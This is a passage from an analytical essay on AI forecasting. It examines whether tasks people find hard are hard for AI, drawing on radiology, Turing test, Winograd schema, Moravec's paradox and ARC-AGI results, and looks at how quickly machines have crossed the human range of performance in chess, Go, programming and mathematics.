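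The growth in demand is disputed. The economist David Cutler and his coauthors argued in 2026 that declining use of imaging had let the country meet demand without more radiologists. Gonzalez (2026), in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, reports a reply that their main source ended in 2016 and that use of CT and MRI has risen substantially since. If Cutler is right, rising demand explains less of why the jobs survived, and slow adoption of AI explains more.

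In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his coauthors made a better forecast about radiology than Hinton did, because they had looked at what radiologists do all day. They listed tasks that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it, but left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do them. Erdil criticizes the book for assuming that AI would remain a tool for prediction. Hinton has since accepted much of the criticism of his own forecast. In 2025 he said that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he admitted focusing on it too narrowly.

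The premise also affects how people grade the forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records Hinton's claim as "deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years", along with his advice, and marks it as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That growth is good evidence against the advice, but it does not show whether machines read scans better, since a hospital may keep its radiologists either way.

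### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with five-minute conversations. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, interrogators correctly identified the person in only 27% of games. Without the character, they were right in 64%, which also meets Turing's standard. They were right in 77% of games against ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

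That experiment puts Turing's forecast about 25 years too early, but other versions of the test give other dates. The organizers of a 2014 contest declared that a chatbot had passed after it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges. AI Forecast Ledger still lists a forecast that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 as "on track" rather than fulfilled.

A human comparison probably did contribute to Turing's error, though it had little to do with how easily people talk. He started from estimates that the brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, supposed that most of this holds visual memories, and concluded that 10⁹ would be enough for the game. He calculated that sixty programmers working at his own pace of a thousand digits a day could fill that storage in fifty years, though he preferred the idea of building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.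 Ordinary computers had 10⁹ digits of memory by about 2000, as he expected, but nobody knew what program or data to put in it. Meta's Llama 3.1, the other modern model that did well in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller model might also pass, so his storage estimate may have been off by less than that.

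### The Winograd Schema Challenge

ELIZA's results suggest that a program can do well in Turing's game by evading questions. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement based on Winograd schemas in 2011 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", it means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which one is meant, and the designers tried to choose sentences that a program could not solve by counting which words tend to occur together. People answer by picturing a trophy and a suitcase, so the designers expected a successful machine to need common-sense knowledge too.

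In the only formal contest, held in 2016, the best program got 58% of the problems right, not far above guessing, while people get more than 90%. Three years later, in *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on about 40,000 similar problems, and it scored 90% on the original challenge. Nobody had given it a store of common-sense facts or rules for reasoning with them. Sakaguchi's group also tested the model on a harder set of their own problems, after removing many that could be solved by word associations. It scored 79%, and people scored 94%.

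*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote with others, accepts that machines had passed the test but denies that they had thereby acquired common sense. If that is right, the premise was false, because a machine could pass without the common sense that people use. The designers had not predicted a date, so the error can't be measured in years. But a forecaster who relied on the premise would have expected machines to pass only after someone developed a theory of common-sense reasoning, and machines passed without one.

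### Translation, a moving table and an economics exam

In 1979, Hofstadter speculated that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. He made a similar argument about translation in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). He gave the program an English passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". It translated this phrase into French as "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the point because "sa" agrees with the noun "voiture" and does not show who owns the car. A human translator would notice the problem by thinking about the couple. Hofstadter concluded that machines would translate really well only once they had ideas, emotions and experiences like people's, which he thought was extremely far away.

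Progress was much faster than Hofstadter expected, and in a 2023 interview he described the shock of seeing his beliefs about AI collapse. His premise that good translation needs human understanding made him too pessimistic about ordinary prose. By 2024, general-purpose language models led many of the language pairs in the main annual machine translation (MT) competition, although its organizers subtitled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, a study from the same year, found that professional translators still did better on literature, so the 2024 results did not refute him on novels and poems, which he cared about most.

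In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted that a model trained only on text, even one as advanced as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. ChatGPT came out that November, and when users asked it what would happen to the object, it answered correctly. It is unlikely to have learned the answer from LeCun's interview, because OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the model's main training data.

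LeCun clearly made this error by reasoning from the human case. People learn how objects move by watching and handling them, so he inferred that text lacked this information. But text can imply a fact that no sentence states. A model trained on thousands of accounts of plates on trays and boxes on carts has plenty of evidence about what happens to things when their support moves.

In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on a labor economics midterm that the economist Bryan Caplan had designed to test understanding more than memory. Caplan bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one in March 2023, and Caplan went on to lose the bet years before the deadline. He had assumed that a student needs understanding for such an exam and that machines were not close to having it. But he also wrote that AI enthusiasts had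 "cried wolf for decades", which is a reason unrelated to human thinking. A forecaster who distrusted them for that reason alone might have made the same bet, so his reasoning from human students explains only part of the error.

### Passing a test and having the ability

Skeptics reply to results like these that passing a test is not the same as having the ability. A model may have seen the questions before, or may use a shortcut that works only on the test. The 11-point gap between the original Winograd sentences and the filtered ones supports this objection, and so does the history of radiology. Mousa describes software from the 1990s that helped doctors find more breast cancers in trials. But in a study of 43 American clinics, the seven that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer than before. The objection deserves a great deal of weight in forecasts of what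 machines will do for patients.

The pessimists argued that passing the test requires understanding and that machines would not have understanding soon. Once a machine passes, at least one of these premises must be false. Skeptics usually give up the first and keep the second, as Davis and Morgenstern did. They may be right about understanding, but that does not justify their forecast about the test itself. The first premise connected understanding to the score, and without it they had no grounds for predicting that machines would fail.

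Several of these predictions can therefore be scored without deciding whether machines understand. Turing named a percentage and a time limit, and Caplan named a grade and a deadline. LeCun's claim is harder to score because "never learn" could mean two things. If it means never answering the question about the table correctly, he was wrong within a year. If it means never reliably grasping how objects behave, one right answer does not settle the matter, and a fair test would need many unfamiliar physical situations. Karpathy wrote of understanding a photograph "as you or I do" and Hofstadter of machines with ideas and emotions, but neither specified a result that would show a machine had achieved this.

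## Does what people find hard predict what AI finds hard?

If human projection were sound, machines should learn to walk before they learn calculus. Many AI researchers believe nearly the opposite.

Both views are claims about how human difficulty correlates with machine difficulty across tasks. If human projection is right, the correlation is positive. If the researchers are right, it is negative, and forecasters should expect machines to master tasks that are hard for people before tasks that are easy for them. If it is close to zero, human difficulty doesn't help forecasters predict machine difficulty.

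### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the idea that the tasks hardest for people tend to be the easiest for AI, and vice versa. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement evolved over a billion years, so people use them superbly and without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Moravec thought this was why it seems difficult to us, even though it is not very difficult in itself.

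*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. People find the multiplication hard and the boxes easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

Erdil thinks a skill's age cannot fully explain how hard it is for computers. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He adds the condition that getting better at the skill must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly.

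Evolution could not have stored finished skills in our genes. By Erdil's estimate, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the connections in a brain hold about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. Evolution could instead improve the brain's design and how it learns. AI developers have no design or learning method as good for evolutionarily old skills, but they can partly make up for this by training on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate tasks early when evolution has done little to prepare us for them and there is plenty of data.

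Erdil also suggests a way to spot such tasks. People tend to call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well, but evolution may have produced that uniformity by perfecting the skill. If so, a large gap between the median person and the best after equal training suggests that machines will master the task early. His early candidates include the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior management. He expects machines to take longer to match car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

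Within a year of Erdil's essay, leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on olympiad mathematics. That fits his order, though olympiad problems are not research, and mathematics has the added advantage that machines can practice on problems with known answers. The rule about gaps is hard to apply, because a forecaster can make a skill look uniform or varied by choosing how to measure it. One reader objected that Olympic gymnasts are also far better than ordinary people at moving their bodies. Another replied that a walker needs only about 4.5 times as long as the record holder to finish a marathon, while an ordinary chess player with 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best. But there is no common unit for comparing a gap in marathon times with a gap in chess results.

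### Narayanan's objection

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result depends on which tasks go into the sample. Narayanan sorts them into four groups:

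| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

According to Narayanan, researchers remember the tasks on which people and machines differ and forget the rest. This is because they are interested in tasks like soccer, which people prove is possible, and web search, which makes people more productive. Programmers also solve thousands of tasks like tic-tac-toe, but nobody remarks on it, and hardly anyone works on reading undeciphered scripts because there is so little progress to report.

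A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, and 10 fall into each of the other two groups. The correlation between the human and machine ratings is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6.

A researcher who looks only at the 20 tasks on which people and AI differ will find a correlation of −1 between human and AI difficulty. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes a similar case and concludes that the two are "just not particularly aligned at all", rather than opposites.

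Narayanan's argument explains how researchers could see a negative correlation that isn't there. It cannot establish the true correlation, because nobody has a list of all tasks, and the number of easy or hard tasks depends on how finely one divides them. Forecasters also seldom need the correlation for all tasks. They mostly want to know in what order machines will learn the tasks that people can do and machines cannot do yet, and a table of what is hard today does not give that order.

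Narayanan's objection to the evolutionary story is about what counts as reasoning. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs work when somebody has specified all the rules, but they fail in the open world, where reasoning requires common sense. Believers in Moravec's paradox themselves list common sense among the things that are hard for AI. If Narayanan is right, reasoning was easy for machines only in closed domains like chess.

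Narayanan also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognizing objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement existed before *Mind Children* appeared, and the missing step was running them on graphics chips. Anyone who had trusted the paradox in 2011 would have expected vision to stay hard. He worries that people now take the same false comfort about robots.

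### Measured correlations

Some researchers have made the comparison that Narayanan asks for, though only on particular sets of questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions in science, mathematics and reasoning. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

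P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The formula has the same form as the one for chess ratings, with a question in the place of the opponent.

Kordi's group then compared these difficulties with signs that a question is hard for people, such as its school grade, its length, the number of steps in its solution or an expert's rating. Most of the correlations were close to zero and several were negative. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with machine difficulty in a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 in the competition set. None of these signs measures how often people get a question wrong. A long question can be easy, so the low correlations may partly reflect poor measures of human difficulty.

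In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) measured how hard adults found 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They gave each problem to an average of about 42 adults and defined its difficulty as the share who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave all the problems to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including those that almost every adult solved. Human difficulty accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in its results. Dreyfuss and Raux caution that results from one old model cannot support a general claim.

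Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers. How hard human experts found the grading had no detectable effect on how well the models did it, and some of the easiest grading tasks for people were the hardest for the models. However, all 890 results come from the same ten test questions, a small sample for estimating how difficulty for people relates to difficulty for models.

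Work on embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, gives a higher figure. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 such models at sorting texts into given categories, grouping them by topic, ranking documents by relevance and rating how similar two sentences are. People averaged 77.6 points and the best model 80.1. Across the 14 combinations of task type and language with published scores, the correlation between people's scores and the best model's is about 0.5.

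With only 14 data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8. It also falls to about 0.3 without the three document-ranking combinations, on which people and the model both scored around 90. Each type of task has its own scoring method, so some of the agreement may come from the scales.

The choice of tasks changes the answer so much partly because some question sets span a wider range of difficulty than others. Adding tic-tac-toe and stock prediction to any of these sets would raise the correlation, because people and machines would both do well on the first and badly on the second. Defective questions can also raise it, since a vague instruction or a wrong answer key can lower everyone's score. El Assadi and colleagues found that people often did badly on tasks where the human judges disagreed about the right answer. Test designers can lower the correlation by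 keeping only questions that people can answer and current models cannot, because human difficulty then can't explain why the models fail. The measure of human difficulty matters too. For instance, AI systems succeed less often on software tasks that take a skilled person longer.

Forecasters therefore cannot rely on a single correlation between what people find hard and what AI finds hard. The correlation can be positive across a broad mix of tasks even if it is zero among the problems in one school test.

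### How people predict what AI can do

People may assume that difficulty for humans predicts difficulty for AI, whether or not the two are correlated. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with their mathematics problems, which suited the test because ChatGPT's success on them was unrelated to how hard humans found them.

They describe human projection with a simple formula. If a task has difficulty h for people and a for AI, a person judges its difficulty for AI to be

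λh + (1 − λ)a,

where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection. The person also assumes that each test-taker has a single level of ability. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

In the first experiment, 911 people tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each correctly. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, the estimates fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for the random person. Participants gave ChatGPT a chance of about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but it answered about 80% of both correctly.

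Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. The errors on easy and hard problems canceled out, so checking only the average would have missed them.

As problems got harder, participants' estimates fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. Participants may still have fully projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but thought it was better at mathematics than most people and so less affected by hard problems. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person, Dreyfuss and Raux found that estimates for that person fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

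Participants also learned from results in the way the formula implies. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then revised the estimate. According to the published slopes, a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on a hard problem lowered it by about 5 points less than one on an easy problem, but neither difference was justified for ChatGPT.

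In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people decide when to use AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI and saw each result. They then chose who should do a final ten problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, which would give 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using AI throughout. In theory, someone who projects fully will never settle on this split, because after seeing the AI beat people on hard problems, they will conclude that it is more able and must be better at the easy ones too.

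Some participants saw an AI called Morgan, with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% handed every problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best split, compared with 73% in the black-box group. So even with a humanlike AI, most people did not fully project human difficulty onto it.

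These figures come from 117 people who were told that the easy problems were at grade-school level and the hard ones at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who were not told this, the black box also reduced full reliance on AI, but it did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for people. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but it still reduced full reliance after the researchers adjusted for that.

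The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to one of its prepared answers, and sometimes picks the wrong one. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on which baby food to choose. Both answers are useless, but a person could make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half of them saw useless answers that a reasonable person might give, and the other half saw stranger ones.

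The strange mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) used it. The chatbot was mostly accurate, and strange mistakes are probably less informative about a program that matches texts than about a person. But this experiment concerns the similarity between answers, so it is evidence of a broader habit of judging AI by human standards rather than of the specific assumption that AI finds hard what people find hard.

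People generalize from some of an AI's results but not others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimates unchanged. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy did not make them expect correct arithmetic. They did generalize when two subjects seemed related, and a small language model trained on the judgments could predict fairly well when they would.

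Vafa and colleagues used that model to simulate people deciding which questions to give to each of eight AI systems. When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best. When mistakes were so serious that a person would want 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The differences are small, but a capable model could plausibly do worse because its many correct answers lead people to expect correct answers where it fails. Llama-2, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which people who had seen its first answer did not expect.

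All these participants judged existing systems, mostly as ordinary users, and none forecast what later systems would do. The researchers did not recruit AI experts. A specialist who knows what a model was trained on may be less likely to assume that it finds hard what people find hard, or may make the same assumption with more confidence. The experiments make it plausible that this assumption influenced expert forecasts, but showing that it did requires evidence from the forecasters' own reasoning.

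### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, failing to learn one kind of task that people learn readily is enough to show that a system is not AGI. The tests therefore draw on only one group in Narayanan's table, so a low AI score on them is not evidence that tasks people find easy are generally hard for AI.

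In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver looks at a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Two people tried the private puzzles of the first version and scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two had to solve it. A puzzle could therefore count as easy for people even if eight of the ten who tried it failed.

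Each version of ARC-AGI lasted less time than the one before. The first went unsolved for five years, until the arrival of AI models that reason at length before answering (TBPN Digest, *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3*, 2026). About a year later, models released in November and December 2025 mastered the second. Open-source programs that run offline, for which ARC Prize also holds a contest, took longer to do well on ARC-AGI-2. The winning score was 24% in 2025 and 91% in December 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

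On March 25, 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes it as hundreds of games without instructions, rules or stated goals. Players have to find out by experiment what each game is and how to win it. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was still only 7.78% in July. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

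That score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model reached 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Zeng and colleagues found a larger effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13% on the public games in the ordinary way and 95% in their harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Taking the low scores in July as proof that the models could not work out unfamiliar rules was auxiliary oversight, because much of the obstacle lay outside the models.

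The human baseline changed as well. ARC Prize at first compared AI with the second-best person on each level. It later switched to more typical play because, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the original standard rewarded luck. An easier standard can raise an AI system's score without any change in the system. But GPT-6 Astra also did well by raw action count, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

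Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers thought that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more actions than people, and that this difference would last. It disappeared in just over five months. The researchers had good evidence about the systems of the day, but they wrongly expected a current weakness to persist, much as believers in Moravec's paradox did with vision.

GPT-6 Astra's result also bears on Narayanan's claim that AI reasoning works in closed domains and remains "very much unsolved" in open-ended ones such as law and scientific research. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the games' rules and goals, which a chess program is given at the start. Reasoning machines therefore no longer need somebody to specify the rules, as was necessary with STRIPS. But the games are still closed in other ways. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not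 represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called GPT-6 Astra impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks and perform best where answers can be checked. Narayanan had suggested a similar limit, since a program can play millions of chess games and learn at once which it won, but cannot get quick and reliable verdicts on millions of legal arguments. If they are right, how easily a machine can check its answers is a better guide for forecasters than how hard people find the task.

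## How fast do machines pass from weak to strong human performance?

What people find hard is a poor guide to which tasks machines will master first, but forecasters can still ask how long a program that matches a beginner at some task will take to beat the best person. The human range on a given task is the span from a beginner or weak performer to the best human performer. If machines cross it in days, people will get almost no warning before a program that is worse than most workers becomes better than all of them. If machines take decades, they and people will have roughly equal skill for a long time.

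### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the range of human intelligence looks wide only because we are human. People deal only with other people, so they picture a scale with a "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) called this view "parochial" and drew a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end. His main evidence was that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by a few genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more in design. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into "a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

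Yudkowsky was in effect accusing other people of anthropocentric bias. Hofstadter, who saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, replied that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

The 2008 essay gives no dates, but readers drew a forecast from it. In this forecast, as Alexander (2017) describes it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach that of an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's the next day. Alexander had found the argument convincing until he saw how long machines had taken to improve at chess and other tasks.

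Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputed the inference that AI will pass quickly from weak to strong human performance because human brains are similar. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix quickly because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. An inventor whose homemade car has just reached the same low speed still has to do that work. A weak human mind may likewise be a good design with faults in it. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design.

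Others think the range of human ability is wide. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, cites a 1957 study in which a laboratory's best researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, and a university mathematics contest in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. AI Impacts concedes that such gaps may come from training or motivation as well as ability, and that differences among people reveal little about the pace of AI. Its argument removes a reason to expect machines to cross the range quickly but gives no reason to expect them to cross it slowly, so the time machines have actually taken is better evidence.

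### Crossings before 2022

For each task, AI Impacts picked a weak and a strong human standard, looked for the year a machine first met each, and calculated the number of years between them. The table shows these results and one from *AI Performance on Human Tasks* for limit poker, in which bet sizes are fixed.

| Task | Weak standard met | Strong standard met | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
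| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 2016 | 20 |
| Limit poker | 1997 | 2015 | 18 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Most of the starting dates are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts had two unsourced graphs and used the one that gave the shorter crossing. For Go, Grace relied on informed guesses by the programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, because early programs did not play in rated tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts from a program that its author showed on television in 1956. The evidence for the program's skill includes a report that demonstrating it to IBM's shareholders raised the share price by 15 points.

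Some of the end points are doubtful too. In draughts, the program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley. It became champion in 1994 when he withdrew because of cancer after six draws. The poker crossing starts with a program that was already better than average and ends with one that nobody can beat. Another program had beaten a team of six professionals several years earlier, and ending the crossing there would shorten it to about a decade.

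The StarCraft figure comes from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). The crossing starts with the original game and ends with its sequel, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who ranked about 13th on that year's circuit. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that many observers complained AlphaStar could give commands faster and more accurately than any person. With a stricter speed limit, the crossing would have taken longer.

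The eye-disease case covers only the top of the human performance range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with specialists and finds that the first program, in 1996, already performed just below them. Her summary gives "around ten years" for the rest of the crossing, but her dates are 20 years apart.

Even if several of these dates are off by five years, machines still took decades to cross the human range in chess, draughts and Go. Yudkowsky's diagram also implies that machines should spend much longer below the human range than inside it. In chess they spent almost no time below it, because the first complete program already played about as well as a beginner. In draughts they spent about four years below it, and in Go at most 19.

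Progress in naming objects in photographs fits the diagram much better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs took more than 14 years to match untrained people, then only three more to match a trained person.

Alexander suggests a reason for the difference. He compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that has been locked so that it runs only Minecraft. A child who needs a calculator has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it will be very slow. Chess may make similarly poor use of a brain that evolved for other things. If so, weak players are close to the bottom of what is possible, and most of the scale lies between them and the champion. Evolution did prepare people to recognize objects, so even an untrained person does it well and little of the scale is left above them. But Alexander saw a problem with this explanation,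 because driving also relies on sight and movement, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

### Crossings since 2022

Machines crossed the human range in mathematics and programming in a few years. Under Alexander's explanation, they should have crossed it slowly, because both are recent skills, like chess.

The website Codeforces rates competitive programmers with a system much like the one in chess. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 had a rating of 392 in March 2023, which put it in the bottom 5% of human competitors. GPT-4o reached 808 in May 2024, and o3, which OpenAI announced that December, reached 2724, better than 99.8% of competitors. Ratings rose 2,332 points in 21 months, while chess programs took 49 years to gain about 2,100. The two scales cover different groups of people, so the comparison is rough.

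In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median Codeforces competitor by generating huge numbers of candidate programs and filtering them. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. AI systems took a little over three and a half years to go from matching the median competitor to outperforming the best team.

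In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, above the student. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the problems in September 2024, above the medalist. On the olympiad itself, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 in July 2024, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, though a few of the human contestants got full marks.

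Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. Some of his defenders say language models reached an ordinary human level quickly by imitating human writing, then slowed down because there is much less expert writing to imitate. The Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models do not fit this explanation. They rose 416 points in the 14 months before May 2024 and 1,916 in the seven months after it, when the models were already well into the human range. However, programming answers are easy to check, so a model can practice on them without expert examples. The defenders could still be right about tasks whose answers are hard to check.

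### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Some of the disagreement about the width of the human range is about units. Alexander gives the example of a measure relating brain size to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), while the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five points against two).

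The same choice affects how fast machines appear to cross the human range. The best chess program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, 2000 in 1979 and 2552 in 1990. Kasparov's highest rating, rounded to the nearest hundred, was 2900. In rating points, machines had covered 57% of the range between a beginner and Kasparov by 1979 (1,200 of 2,100 points) and 83% by 1990.

Now measure the same programs by the points they could expect from 100 games against Kasparov. For the program of 1979, the Elo formula gives

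100 / (1 + 10^((2900 − 2000)/400)) = 0.6.

Against the champion, the 1957 program could expect almost no points and the 1990 program about 12. An equal player would expect 50, so machines had covered about 1% of the range by 1979 and 24% by 1990. If Deep Blue's victory in 1997 counts as becoming equal, they covered the other 76% in seven years. A forecaster who looked only at results against the champion would have seen almost no progress for the first two decades and a sudden rise at the end, even though ratings improved fairly steadily over all four decades.

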